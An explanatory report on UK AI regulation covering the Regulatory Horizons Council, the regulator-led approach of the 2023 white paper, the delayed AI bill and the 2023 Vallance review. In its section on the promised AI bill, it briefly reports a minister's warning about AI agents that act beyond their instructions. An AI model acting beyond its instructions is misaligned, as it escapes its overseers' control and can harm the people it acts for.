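# The Regulatory Horizons Council and the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation

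## What is the Regulatory Horizons Council, and what does it mean by innovation-friendly regulation?

The Regulatory Horizons Council is an independent committee of experts that advises the UK government on regulating new technologies. It looks for changes in regulation that would let useful inventions reach the public quickly and safely. It has about half a dozen members and a small staff of civil servants, and it cannot make rules. Its subjects have included fusion energy, drones, and devices that read or alter brain activity, and one of its reports dealt with AI as a medical device.

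The Council matters to UK AI policy mainly for its general ideas about regulation. It argued in *Closing the gap* (2022) that government should give regulators room to use their judgement, try guidance and standards before legislation, and pool scarce expertise in subjects such as AI. A regulator here means a public body with legal duties and powers over an industry or a type of risk, as Ofcom has over communications. A month after the report, the government published its first outline of an AI policy, which also relied on existing regulators and put off new legislation.

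### Origin, members and powers

The government promised to create the Council in a 2019 white paper (a formal statement of policy) called *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. Cathryn Ross, the Council's first chair, described the government's reasoning in the Technology Policy Institute's *Cathryn Ross on the Regulatory Horizons Council and Re-Imagining Regulation* (2022). Officials had listed the barriers that kept the UK from benefiting from new technology, and one was regulation that stopped a product before a firm could start up or grow. According to the Regulatory Horizons Council's *About us* page, its remit ranges from scanning for new technologies to monitoring the government's progress on reforms the Council has recommended.

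Ross had been chief executive of Ofwat, the water regulator. While she chaired the Council, she worked first for BT and then for Thames Water, both regulated companies. The other five members in 2020 were Alastair Denniston, an eye doctor who specialises in health AI; Andy Greenfield, a geneticist; Matt Ridley, a writer on innovation who sat in the House of Lords at the time; Joyce Tait, who studies the governance of innovation at Edinburgh; and Parag Vyas, a consultant. Christopher Hodges, an emeritus professor of justice systems at Oxford, succeeded Ross in summer 2022, and the Council's page lists no later chair. In 2023, at the chair's request, the science secretary added two members from industry, Lucy Mason and Graeme Malcolm.

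The Council chooses which topics to advise the government on and reaches its own conclusions, but it depends on the government for money and staff. Its staff are civil servants, who were based first in the Better Regulation Executive, a unit of the business department, and later in DSIT, the science and technology department.

Ministers may reject the Regulatory Horizons Council's recommendations. Regulators have no legal duty to reply to them, as members noted in June 2022, according to the Council's minutes. At a meeting with the responsible minister in November 2020, members heard that it would be hard to find parliamentary time for new Acts. The Council therefore has a practical reason to favour reforms that don't require a new Act.

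### How the Council works

In 2020 the secretariat compiled a list of 542 emerging innovations for the Council to choose from. Members later judged that this had taken a lot of work and produced much the same results as other people's lists, so they switched to reading existing ones. Other topics came as commissions. For example, a group of officials concerned with gene editing asked for the study of genetic technologies.

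Once it has a topic, the Council chooses a question to answer, which members call the "exam question". For fusion energy, it asked who should regulate fusion plants and what kind of rules would suit the technology in the long run. One or more members then lead a "deep dive" with the secretariat. They interview companies, regulators, academics and officials, hold workshops, and test draft recommendations with the people they would affect. The neurotechnology team consulted 61 stakeholders. The Council then publishes a report.

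The government's response times to the Council's reports varied. It accepted every recommendation on fusion in June 2022, but in November 2021 members had worried about setbacks in getting full responses, especially on medical devices and genetic technologies. They discussed setting deadlines, but the secretariat feared that departments under time pressure would reject more of the advice. The government later promised a substantive reply within three months of a report's publication, or within six if there was a clear reason for the delay (HM Government, 2023).

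### From principles to practice

*Closing the gap* grew out of a question the government put to the Council in its 2021 Innovation Strategy: could a set of high-level principles guide regulation in any sector? Members reviewed the many existing sets of principles, from the five that a government task force issued in 1998 (proportionality, accountability, consistency, transparency and targeting) to the OECD's 2021 recommendation. They found four recurring themes: collaboration, proportionality and adaptability, a focus on outcomes, and attention to the future. Most regulators they spoke to already agreed with such ideas and believed they followed them, but innovators still ran into barriers. The Council therefore decided not to write another list and instead asked why practice fell short of the principles.

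The title also changed from the working name "pro-innovation regulatory principles", which was the government's phrase. In the Technology Policy Institute interview, Ross explains that members grew uncomfortable with it because "it is not the job of regulation to be pro-innovation". In her account, regulation exists to prevent harm, and should do so without needlessly hindering technology that is valuable to society. The Council uses "innovation-friendly" to mean this, which is a more modest aim than the government's wording suggests.

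The Council drew its evidence from a small literature review, discussions with regulators and outside thinkers, its own earlier studies and a survey. The survey went to 58 regulators in two networks that officials already worked with, and 18 replied.

| Answer | Regulators (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Innovation is important in the sector they regulate | 15 |
| Significant innovations appear there every year | 12 |
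| They have enough expertise in the relevant technology | 9 (6 disagreed) |
| Lack of resources limits their contact with other groups | 10 |
| Overlapping or misaligned remits are a challenge | 10 |
| Technologies "falling through the cracks" between regulators are a challenge and a risk | 14 |
| They use guidance, codes of practice or other non-binding tools | 13 |
| They use sandboxes to encourage experiments | 6 |

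These data are limited, and the Regulatory Horizons Council itself declined to generalise from them in the survey annex. Its summary also misstates one result, giving 15 for yearly innovations where the table has 12. The respondents included the data protection regulator, the communications regulator and the body that oversees farriers, but not the financial conduct, medicines or competition regulators. Still, the answers about expertise and gaps between remits are directly relevant to any plan to spread the regulation of one technology across many bodies.

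### The six focal points

The Council grouped the shortfalls under six "focal points" and attached twelve recommendations, most of them addressed to regulators and policymakers.

The Council puts proportionality first. It says a regulator should ask how large a possible harm is, whether it is reversible, whether money could compensate for it, who would suffer it, how soon it might happen and what chain of events would cause it. The regulator should then choose the tool that deals with the risk at the lowest overall cost, including the benefits lost if the rule stops a useful product. It may choose to do nothing, provided it keeps monitoring the risk. The Council therefore recommends that every regulatory impact assessment, the official estimate of a rule's costs and benefits, should cover the effect on innovation.

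Under the second heading, ethics and public engagement, regulators should openly state the values behind their decisions and consult more widely, before settling on a proposal.

The third concerns money. Small firms told the Council that regulators underestimate what delay costs a business with little revenue, and that investors hold back when they cannot tell which rules will apply. The Council suggested panels of investors, including backers of disruptive technologies, modelled on the consumer panels that many regulators already consult.

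Fourth, regulators should consider alternatives to legislation. Guidance is a regulator's published advice on how to comply with the law. It is quick to revise and not normally binding. Standards are agreed technical specifications, usually voluntary, which industry helps to write through bodies such as the British Standards Institution. The Council acknowledges that standards bodies have no duty to serve the public interest, and that the firms that take part can steer the process in their own interest. It also acknowledges that guidance can become binding in practice. Financial firms complained that they had to treat guidance as law although it had not gone through the checks that law requires. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, replied that it did not intend this.

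In a sandbox, a firm tests a new product under real conditions while the regulator supervises and learns. The FCA's is the best-known British example. Firms that outgrew it often struggled with full regulation, so the FCA planned further support for growing firms, known as a "scalebox" or regulatory nursery. Ofgem's experience suggests that demand for trials may be smaller than it looks. The energy regulator received 67 expressions of interest in its first two rounds and set up seven sandboxes, because many applicants only needed someone to explain the existing rules.

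The fifth focal point is timing, and the sixth is culture. The Council wants regulators to reward learning and experiment as well as knowing the right answer, and to work with firms and the public to define a problem before solving it. In discussing culture, the Council also judged that most regulators lacked expertise in AI and would probably fail if each tried to hire its own specialists, who were scarce. It recommended either giving an existing body, such as the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an explicit remit to advise all regulators, or setting up a shared panel.

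### Too early, too late, too heavy

Regulators act on a technology while knowledge of it is still changing, which the Council calls the "pacing problem". An early rule may outlaw uses that nobody has thought of yet, or impose costs that a firm cannot afford. The Council cites vaping, which was not subject to the tight rules on smoking, as a case where waiting helped. It says British product-safety rules did more for smokers' health than the bans tried elsewhere.

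Waiting too long to regulate can create risks for companies, as it did in fusion. Investors knew that the state would regulate fusion plants, but not which regulator would do it or how, so a company that went ahead risked spending heavily on a design that the eventual rules would not allow. Rules can also stop matching what people do. Private electric scooters were legal to buy but illegal to ride on public roads. People rode them anyway, and London's police seized more than 3,600 in 2021.

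Drone regulation in the UK shows how a burden can defeat its own purpose. An operator needs approval from the Civil Aviation Authority before flying, but to get it the operator must supply safety data that can only be gathered by logging flying hours. Rwanda's aviation authority instead set an acceptable level of risk and let operators show how they would meet it, whatever the type of flight. Firms there now deliver medical supplies by drone. Rwanda has much less air traffic than Britain, so its example shows only that regulators can avoid the circular requirement, not that its approach would work in Britain.

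The Council recommends tools that make it easier to correct the mistake of regulating too early or too late, without claiming to know which is worse. These tools are shared horizon scanning, sandboxes, reviews after a rule takes effect, and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless someone renews it.

It is harder to say how much badly timed regulation holds back innovation. The Council thinks regulators delayed the development of mobile phones by withholding radio spectrum, but it concedes that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Some of its cases also rest on partisan sources. For example, it cites an article whose title begins "Crony Capitalism" for the claim that a ban on old light bulbs held back LEDs.

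### Does weighing innovation weaken protection?

A regulator has limited staff and attention. If it must also count the benefits of new products, which companies will eagerly describe to it, it may start to tolerate risks it would once have stopped. One regulator in the survey wrote that the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious possible harm before there is full proof, "MUST be incorporated" alongside any innovation principle. The Council's own case studies include a warning from Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, who in a 2018 speech recalled the belief before the financial crisis that firms would succeed if left to themselves, and said it had not worked out that way.

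The Council replies that protecting the public also helps innovators because it builds trust. People take up a new product more readily when they know that someone has tested it and that they can get redress if it fails. If regulators let a serious harm through, the public may turn against the whole technology and politicians may respond with harsher rules than necessary. The Council adds that regulators already make moral choices, such as how safe is safe enough, and that publishing their reasoning lets others challenge it. Its model is the fertility regulator's work on mitochondrial donation, a treatment that prevents a mother passing on certain genetic diseases. In 2012 the regulator ran workshops, a survey and open meetings, and found that people generally supported the treatment, provided it was safe enough and properly regulated. Parliament then legislated, and licensing followed in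 2017.

The argument from trust is strongest where people can see a harm and trace it to a product. Where a harm is hidden or thinly spread, a firm may lose no trust by causing it, and protection then conflicts with innovation. The Council tells regulators to weigh both but not how much weight to give each. Good public engagement is also harder than the fertility case suggests. Only two of the 18 regulators surveyed used citizens' juries. According to the Council's minutes for August 2022, its own team found it unfeasible to engage the public directly for the neurotechnology study and drew on an earlier exercise instead.

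### The government's response

Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, wrote in the foreword to *Closing the gap* that he looked forward to responding. The government does not appear to have published a formal response, although it did publish them for the fusion report and, later, for one on engineering biology. This may be partly because many of the recommendations in *Closing the gap* were for regulators to carry out, and no single department was responsible for the rest.

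The government came closest to answering *Closing the gap* seventeen months later, when it replied to a separate review by its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean. It cited the report and agreed that regulation is not always the best way to make a technology safe, and that regulators should weigh benefits as well as risks. It also announced that officials must now assess how every new regulation affects innovation. This was close to what the Council had recommended, although the government did not credit the Council with the change.

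The Regulatory Horizons Council's *Closing the Gap Series Overview* (2024) described the Council's recommendations as "well received" and mentioned no formal reply. It announced three follow-up projects on helping small firms grow, balancing innovation with protection, and the culture of regulators.

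## How does the UK regulate AI through existing regulators, and does it work?

The UK has no general law on AI and no AI regulator. Existing regulators of medicines, banks, broadcasting and personal data oversee the use of AI in their own fields. In March 2023 the government asked all of them to follow five shared principles, which have no legal force. This arrangement is most likely to work where a capable regulator and a suitable law already exist. It is weak where either is missing, and it hardly applies to the companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. Conservative and Labour ministers both said in 2024 that those companies might need binding rules, but by December 2026 neither party had introduced a bill.

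### From the 2021 strategy to the white paper

In its ten-year *National AI Strategy* (2021), the UK government promised a white paper with a "pro-innovation national position" on governing AI. It already regulated AI sector by sector, and it acknowledged that this could lead to overlaps and inconsistencies, according to Inside Privacy's *The UK government publishes its AI strategy*, a law firm's summary. It had not yet chosen a remedy, but Chris Philp, the minister responsible, said the position would keep "regulatory intervention to a minimum", according to the technology trade body techUK (2021).

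The white paper was due in early 2022, but in July of that year ministers published an outline instead, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). The paper described a patchwork of laws that Parliament had written for other purposes, and companies could not always tell how those laws applied to AI. Two regulators might cover the same use, regulators had different powers, and some risks might have no regulator. The government proposed six principles to bring some order. It relied for coordination mostly on existing arrangements such as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four regulators align their work on digital services. It also told regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures first, and to focus on real risks over hypothetical ones.

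More than 130 organisations and individuals responded, and many wanted firmer coordination. The UK government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, therefore added central functions and raised the possibility of a legal duty on regulators. It also merged the separate items on safety and security, leaving five principles.

The government later softened some of its wording. In 2022 it wrote that legal liability for AI "must always rest with an identified or identifiable legal person", and that regulators might prohibit unexplainable decisions in some high-risk settings, such as a tribunal. In 2023 it asked for clear lines of accountability, said it was too soon to decide who should be liable, and dropped the reference to prohibition.

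### How the model works

The government identifies AI by two features that cause trouble for existing law. Adaptivity means a system learns patterns from data, so even its developers may be unable to explain a particular result. Autonomy means it can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. Any product with both features is within scope. The government did not write a legal definition, because it feared one would soon be out of date, and it left each regulator to work out a more detailed definition for its own field. Two regulators may therefore define AI differently, and the government promised to watch for this.

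Regulators assess the risk of each use of AI rather than assigning a risk level to a technology or a whole sector. The UK government gave the example of critical infrastructure, where software that spots superficial scratches on machinery poses little danger. A chatbot that answers questions for an online clothes shop needs less scrutiny than a similar one that helps diagnose patients. Regulators should also consider the harm of not using AI, such as when a hospital misses a disease that an AI tool would have caught.

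For each use, the regulator considers five cross-sectoral principles.

| Principle | What the government expects |
|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | The system works reliably and securely throughout its life, and those responsible keep checking for risks |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | People can find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and can understand its decisions to a degree that suits the risk |
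| Fairness | The system does not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes |
| Accountability and governance | Organisations oversee the AI they supply or use, and it is clear who answers for it |
| Contestability and redress | People can, where appropriate, challenge a decision that harms them |

Regulators have wide discretion in applying the principles. They can issue guidance, alone or jointly, or point companies to technical standards. They can also conclude that a principle needs no action in their sector. When two principles conflict, the regulator decides which should prevail.

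Central government supports the regulators and oversees the framework as a whole. Its functions include keeping a register of AI risks across the economy, monitoring new developments, finding gaps and contradictions between regulators, helping companies follow the rules (partly through a sandbox) and measuring whether the framework works. The government took on these tasks at first and said that an independent body might later do them better. Until then, a department whose job includes promoting the AI industry would also judge whether the rules were strict enough.

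The last element was a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. The government expected to introduce it "when parliamentary time allows", unless monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles well without it. The duty would require a regulator to show that it had considered each principle, but not to act on it.

### One insurer, four sets of rules

The UK government illustrated this with a fictional company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, which is designing an algorithm to set premiums that match each client's risk. The company is subject to data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces, and the Equality Act 2010, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission oversees. General consumer law covers its dealings with clients, and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 brings insurers under the Financial Conduct Authority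 (FCA).

These rules can conflict. Suppose the algorithm charges more in certain postcodes because past claims there were high, and most of the people living there belong to one ethnic group. A price that reflects risk may satisfy the FCA, but under the Equality Act the company may still have to justify charging that group more. To check whether its prices differ by ethnicity, the company would need data on its clients' ethnicity, and data protection law sets stricter conditions for using such data. The government acknowledged in the white paper that it may be hard to check an algorithm for fairness without sensitive personal data, but left regulators to resolve the problem.

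In the government's example, the company has delayed its product because it cannot work out how to comply. The principles would not change the laws it faces, but the government hopes they would lead the ICO, the equality commission and the FCA to write joint guidance on AI in insurance, perhaps with template risk assessments and references to standards for reducing bias. The company could then follow one set of advice and spend less on lawyers.

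Its clients would gain less because, according to the government, the non-statutory approach would create no new rights or routes to redress. A client who suspects an unfair premium therefore has the same remedies as before. The three regulators also have no obligation to write the guidance.

### Where no regulator has authority

Insurers have a regulator, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, found in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy have none, or only partial oversight. Its examples included recruitment, much of policing and education, central government's administration of benefits, and ordinary retail. In these areas, nobody was clearly responsible for applying the principles.

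The government also used recruitment as an example in its white paper. A second fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, sells software that shortlists job applicants. The government expected the ICO and the equality commission to write guidance with the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate. The inspectorate oversaw recruitment agencies, so an employer running the same software itself would have been outside its remit.

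The government said that the central functions would find such gaps, and that ministers could then change a regulator's remit or ask Parliament for a law. It pointed to self-driving vehicles. British road law relied on licensing human drivers, and no regulator could extend it to cars that drive themselves. Parliament closed that gap with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, about six years after the Law Commissions began to review the subject. So the method can work, but it is slow and depends on ministers finding time for a bill.

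### Unequal powers and expertise

The UK government conceded in 2022 that some regulators' powers were not flexible enough to apply the principles, though it did not think all regulators needed equal powers. In the white paper, it also reported that many regulators might have gaps in their expertise, both in AI and in how several regulators' rules can apply to a single use of it. The government worried too that a few confident regulators might begin to dominate and interpret their remits too broadly.

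The government proposed to pool experts or to build on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help regulators develop skills and tools for AI, which the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged clearly insufficient in May 2024. The sum is small for regulators that must share it and examine products from some of the world's richest companies.

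### Principles without legal force

Some regulators told the government that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that without one, a regulator must put its statutory duties ahead of any principle that conflicts with them, and may have to ignore the principle. It recommended that the government legislate for the duty to have due regard to the principles.

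The UK government replied that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and would make it harder to respond to technological change. It could also fairly point out that the laws underlying the principles are binding. If AI Fairness Insurance discriminates unlawfully, its clients can sue without relying on the fairness principle. But lawyers commissioned by the Ada Lovelace Institute to analyse how such laws work in practice found that data protection and equality law often failed to protect people from harm by AI or to give them an effective remedy. One reason is that people may never learn that AI played a part in the decision.

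### Models that fit no sector

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write software, summarise a contract or answer a medical question. The government's 2022 policy paper described a start-up that builds on such a model and wants to offer legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. Regulators can deal with each service separately, but none oversees the company that made the underlying model, even though a flaw in the model could affect every product built on it.

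The government acknowledged in the white paper that no single regulator was likely to have such models within its remit, and that placing too much responsibility on either their developers or the businesses that use them could do harm. It nevertheless called specific action premature. It promised to monitor the models and raised the possibility of requiring developers to report those that take more than a certain amount of computing power to train.

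This objection is the most damaging of the four because it concerns the design of the UK's approach, which more money or better coordination would not fix. Regulating the uses of AI does little about dangers that come from what a model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it. The government's later actions suggest that it came to agree. In November 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models directly. The institute is not a regulator, and developers give it access voluntarily.

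### The case for the model

The government reported that industry welcomed its 2022 outline of the approach and strongly supported starting without legislation. In a briefing, *UK's new pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), the law firm Cooley predicted that those in the industry who think onerous rules hold back innovation would welcome the approach. Companies have an interest in lighter rules, so their approval is weak evidence that the public is safe, though it is better evidence about whether the rules are a burden.

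There are also independent arguments for the UK's approach. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta, Morley and colleagues, 2023) says that a sector-led approach could produce rules suited to each context and allow regulators to experiment. The EU's experience also gives some support to those who preferred to wait. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had barely considered. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

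Roberts and colleagues still doubted the approach would work, fearing that ministers' growing emphasis on innovation would weaken existing checks and that tensions with the devolved governments would hinder progress. They also thought success would depend on decisions elsewhere, above all in the EU, and that Britain might end up reluctantly following others. Cooley similarly argued that many British companies must meet EU rules to sell there, which limits what they gain from lighter rules at home.

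Nobody can yet judge from results whether the UK's approach works. The government promised to measure whether the framework reduced risks and supported innovation, but it does not appear to have published such an evaluation.

### The promised AI bill

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government responded to the white paper consultation in February 2024. It kept the principles non-statutory and issued initial guidance on applying them. It also asked several regulators, including Ofcom, the FCA and the ICO, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. Each was to describe the risks in its sector, its expertise, and what it would do over the following year. The plans made it easier to compare regulators, but they did not show whether enforcement was taking place.

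The response also changed the government's position on general-purpose models. Ministers now accepted that they might eventually need to impose binding requirements on the developers of the most capable models, and that every country would have to legislate once it understood the risks better, but they thought it was too early to do so.

Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, the new government committed to seek "appropriate legislation" but did not announce a bill. In November Peter Kyle, the science secretary, said that a law would come within a year and would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill,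 partly to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that they now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, which would have to wait for the next session of Parliament.

By autumn 2026 Labour had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and AI had become a more urgent subject. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) warned of AI agents that act beyond their instructions. He announced plans for responding to serious incidents and an AI taskforce that reports to the prime minister, but no general AI bill. At about the same time, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

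In December ministers made their position clearer: they would seek international agreement on safeguards before a dedicated domestic law, using Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a new law on the most advanced models and compulsory independent testing before release. He said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). His main worry was that Britain might lose access to the best models, nearly all of which come from abroad. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any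 one country could pass’*, 2026).

That fear has some basis. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent weeks working with developers and the US government to keep the institute's access to models before release. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill has to be careful about offending them. But it is less clear that companies would leave the British market. American developers kept selling models in the EU after its rules for general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called days earlier for testing before release to become the norm.

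The argument about access also does not explain why no government has introduced the duty to have due regard. That duty would apply to British public bodies and impose no requirements on American developers.

Ministers have meanwhile begun to legislate on AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water and was in the House of Lords in October 2026. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it establish how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent their recurrence, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In the comment article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Much will depend on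 the secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. The government intends to draw these up later in consultation with industry.

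## What did the 2023 Vallance review recommend, and what became of it?

The Vallance review was a quick study of how changes in regulation could bring new technologies to market sooner. Its report on digital technologies, published on 15 March 2023, made 11 recommendations, and the government accepted them all the same day. The two that mattered most for AI were to create a sandbox shared by several regulators and to take a clear position on copyright. More than three years later, ministers were still seeking powers for such a sandbox and had not settled the copyright question.

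### A four-month review

Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor, announced the review in the Autumn Statement of November 2022. He asked Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, how to regulate emerging technologies to allow their "rapid and safe introduction", according to the minutes of the Business Innovation Forum, where Vallance presented the work that December. Priya Lakhani, who founded an education company that uses AI, and Matt Clifford, who co-founded a firm that invests in start-ups, helped him with the digital report. Later reports covered other industries, such as life sciences. Angela McLean took over the review when she succeeded Vallance as chief scientific adviser in spring 2023.

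Vallance (2023), in *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, found that more than ten regulators were directly responsible for digital technologies, and that their remits often overlapped and could contradict each other. A company launching a satellite, for example, needed one licence from the aviation regulator, another from Ofcom and possibly a third for export. Regulators also struggled to compete with private companies for AI specialists. They had little to gain from approving something new, so they tended to reduce risk further rather than weigh it against the benefits. An interim letter to Hunt, also headed *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (February 2023), added that sandboxes and advice services take up staff whom regulators can't easily spare.

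Most of this agrees with what the Council had found a year earlier, except on timing. The Council did not claim to know whether it was worse to regulate too early or too late, but Vallance reported that companies were certain that regulating new digital technologies too early was the greater danger. He proposed that Britain should be free to diverge from other countries' rules while a technology is new, learn from trials as it grows, and align with international rules once it is established, so that British companies can sell abroad.

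### What it recommended on AI

Companies told Vallance that Britain had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places in the world to start a company that builds AI models. He therefore wanted the sandbox running within six months. It would relax certain rules for the firms taking part and remove the risk of fines or liability. The four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum would help run it and bring in others as needed. At the end of each trial, the regulators involved would have to reach a joint decision on the licence or the rules. A company facing several sets of rules at once, like the white paper's fictional insurer, would then get one answer. Vallance suggested starting with areas where the rules were unclear, such as generative AI and AI as a medical device.

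The second recommendation concerned the material that generative AI learns from, much of which is under copyright. Copying works so that a computer can analyse them is called text and data mining. UK law has allowed it without the owner's permission since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office proposed to allow it for any purpose, but in February 2023, after protests from the creative industries, a minister told MPs the plan would not go ahead. Six weeks later, Vallance recommended letting developers mine publicly available works, including those under copyright, while owners could still act against any output that infringed their copyright. He also recommended a code of practice, and labels on images made or altered with AI.

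The third recommendation was about AI as a service, in which a company rents an AI system that runs on the supplier's computers. Data protection law gives different duties to a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor", which handles the data on a controller's behalf. It was often unclear which the supplier was, especially if it also used customers' data to improve its model. Vallance asked the ICO to clarify this in its guidance.

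The other eight recommendations covered industry's access to public data, a bill on automated transport, drones (three proposals), liability for satellite launches, legal protection for cyber security researchers, and a general warning against regulating new digital technologies too early. The review made 11 recommendations in all, but the government listed nine in its reply because it counted the three on drones as one.

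### What the government accepted

In its reply, HM Government (2023) said it accepted every recommendation, but its responses to some were less definite. It agreed with the proposal on AI as a service only "in principle", because the ICO is independent and writes its own guidance. It promised to keep considering the merits and risks of protection for cyber security researchers. Vallance had asked for the transport bill that autumn, but the government said it would bring it forward "when parliamentary time allows".

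On copyright, the government changed the proposal itself. The Intellectual Property Office would write a code of practice by the summer, and a developer that signed up could expect copyright owners to offer it a reasonable licence. Developers would still need permission and would probably have to pay for it, whereas Vallance had wanted the law to allow mining for any purpose. The government said it might legislate if the two sides could not agree.

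The white paper followed two weeks later and adopted the proposal for a sandbox. The government planned to start with a pilot in one industry, involving several regulators, before expanding to others. The review had less influence on the white paper's wider approach, because the government had already proposed regulating the uses of AI through existing regulators in July 2022, four months before Hunt commissioned Vallance.

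### From a sandbox to an advice service, and back

Vallance's six months ran out in September 2023. That month the government announced an advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, which the four digital regulators opened in April 2024 as a one-year pilot. A company could submit a question that concerned at least two of them and get a joint reply. This could spare a small firm separate enquiries, but the advice was informal, the firm could not test a product through the hub, and the regulators did not relax any rules. The idea predated the review, since Vallance described the forum as already piloting advice from several regulators at once.

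Some regulators meanwhile set up their own AI sandboxes. In 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority began helping firms test AI in live markets. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, already had a sandbox for medical AI and announced another for mental health technologies in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). These schemes can help a firm whose main difficulty is with one regulator, but they do less for a product that several regulators must approve, which was the case Vallance had in mind.

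In October 2025 Labour ministers moved back towards Vallance's proposal by consulting on an AI Growth Lab, in which companies could test AI products in several industries while the government temporarily changed or lifted particular rules. The main obstacle was that a regulator cannot set aside an Act of Parliament, although it can revise its own guidance and promise not to enforce some of its rules.

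The Regulating for Growth Bill is meant to remove that obstacle. The government announced it in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, and the law firm Pinsent Masons links it to the earlier commitment on the Growth Lab. According to HM Government's July guidance for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the bill would let ministers temporarily change or suspend legislation that obstructs a new product so that approved companies could test it in the live market. If the product proved safe and effective, ministers could make the change permanent. The government has several technologies in mind, including AI, medicines, defence equipment and self-piloting ships. It wants the AI sandboxes to cover "multiple sectors where existing regulatory frameworks currently slow innovation", as quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*.

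These powers go well beyond what Vallance described, because ministers could use the results of a trial to change the law for everyone. That could shorten the wait for legislation, which has delayed other reforms. It would also let ministers make decisions that Parliament normally makes, so it matters which laws the bill stops them from changing and how closely Parliament can check each change.

The Leader of the House of Commons listed the bill for the new session (Campbell, *Thursday 14th May 2026*, 2026). In September HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) still said the bill would deliver the sandbox powers, ready for use in 2027, and the bill does not appear to have become law since. Ministers have kept adding to the plans, and in October the Treasury announced early work on a sandbox for AI agents that defend computer networks (HM Treasury, *Chancellor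 unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

### Copyright without a settlement

The Intellectual Property Office brought AI companies and copyright owners together to draft the code of practice, but they could not agree. The government gave up on the code in February 2024 and did not legislate instead. In December 2024 the Labour government consulted on a version of Vallance's idea, under which developers could mine any work they had lawful access to unless its owner opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly. In March 2026 ministers said they no longer preferred this option, but they did not choose another. The government therefore still lacks the clear position that Vallance had asked for because uncertainty puts off investors.

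The proposal on AI as a service made a little more progress. In 2024 the ICO consulted on how to divide the roles of controller and processor among the companies that build and use generative AI.

### Lord Vallance's own account

By February 2025 Vallance was a member of the House of Lords and a minister in the Labour government, and he reported to Parliament on his own review. *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (Vallance, 2025), a written answer, confirmed that there were 11 recommendations and said that the government had "already made progress", citing the AI and Digital Hub and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as examples.

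The hub and the Act both exist, but neither is quite what Vallance had recommended. He had asked for a sandbox, and the hub only gave advice. The Act is the better example. It came in the parliamentary session he had wanted, though it covers only road vehicles and he had hoped for a bill on automated transport more widely. The Law Commissions had also been working on self-driving cars since 2018, so the review can have done little more than help the bill get parliamentary time. Vallance did not mention the first two recommendations in his report, which were on the sandbox and copyright.

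### The Council and the McLean report

The Council had some contact with the review, but this had little visible effect on the work on AI. According to the Regulatory Horizons Council's *Meeting reports and minutes August 2020 to June 2023*, an official updated members on the review's progress in February 2023. Some members had already been involved, and all wanted to take part further. In April, after the digital report had come out, the review team presented the Council with its recommendations on regulation in general. The minutes do not record what members told the team on either occasion.

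The Council's clearest contribution was in another field, life sciences. The Innogen Institute's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023) records that Joyce Tait, a Council member, worked on the life sciences report. The government thanked her for advice on areas beyond human health. The digital report does not mention the Council. Vallance's February letter praised Britain's rules for fusion energy, which the Council had helped to shape, but credited them to the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

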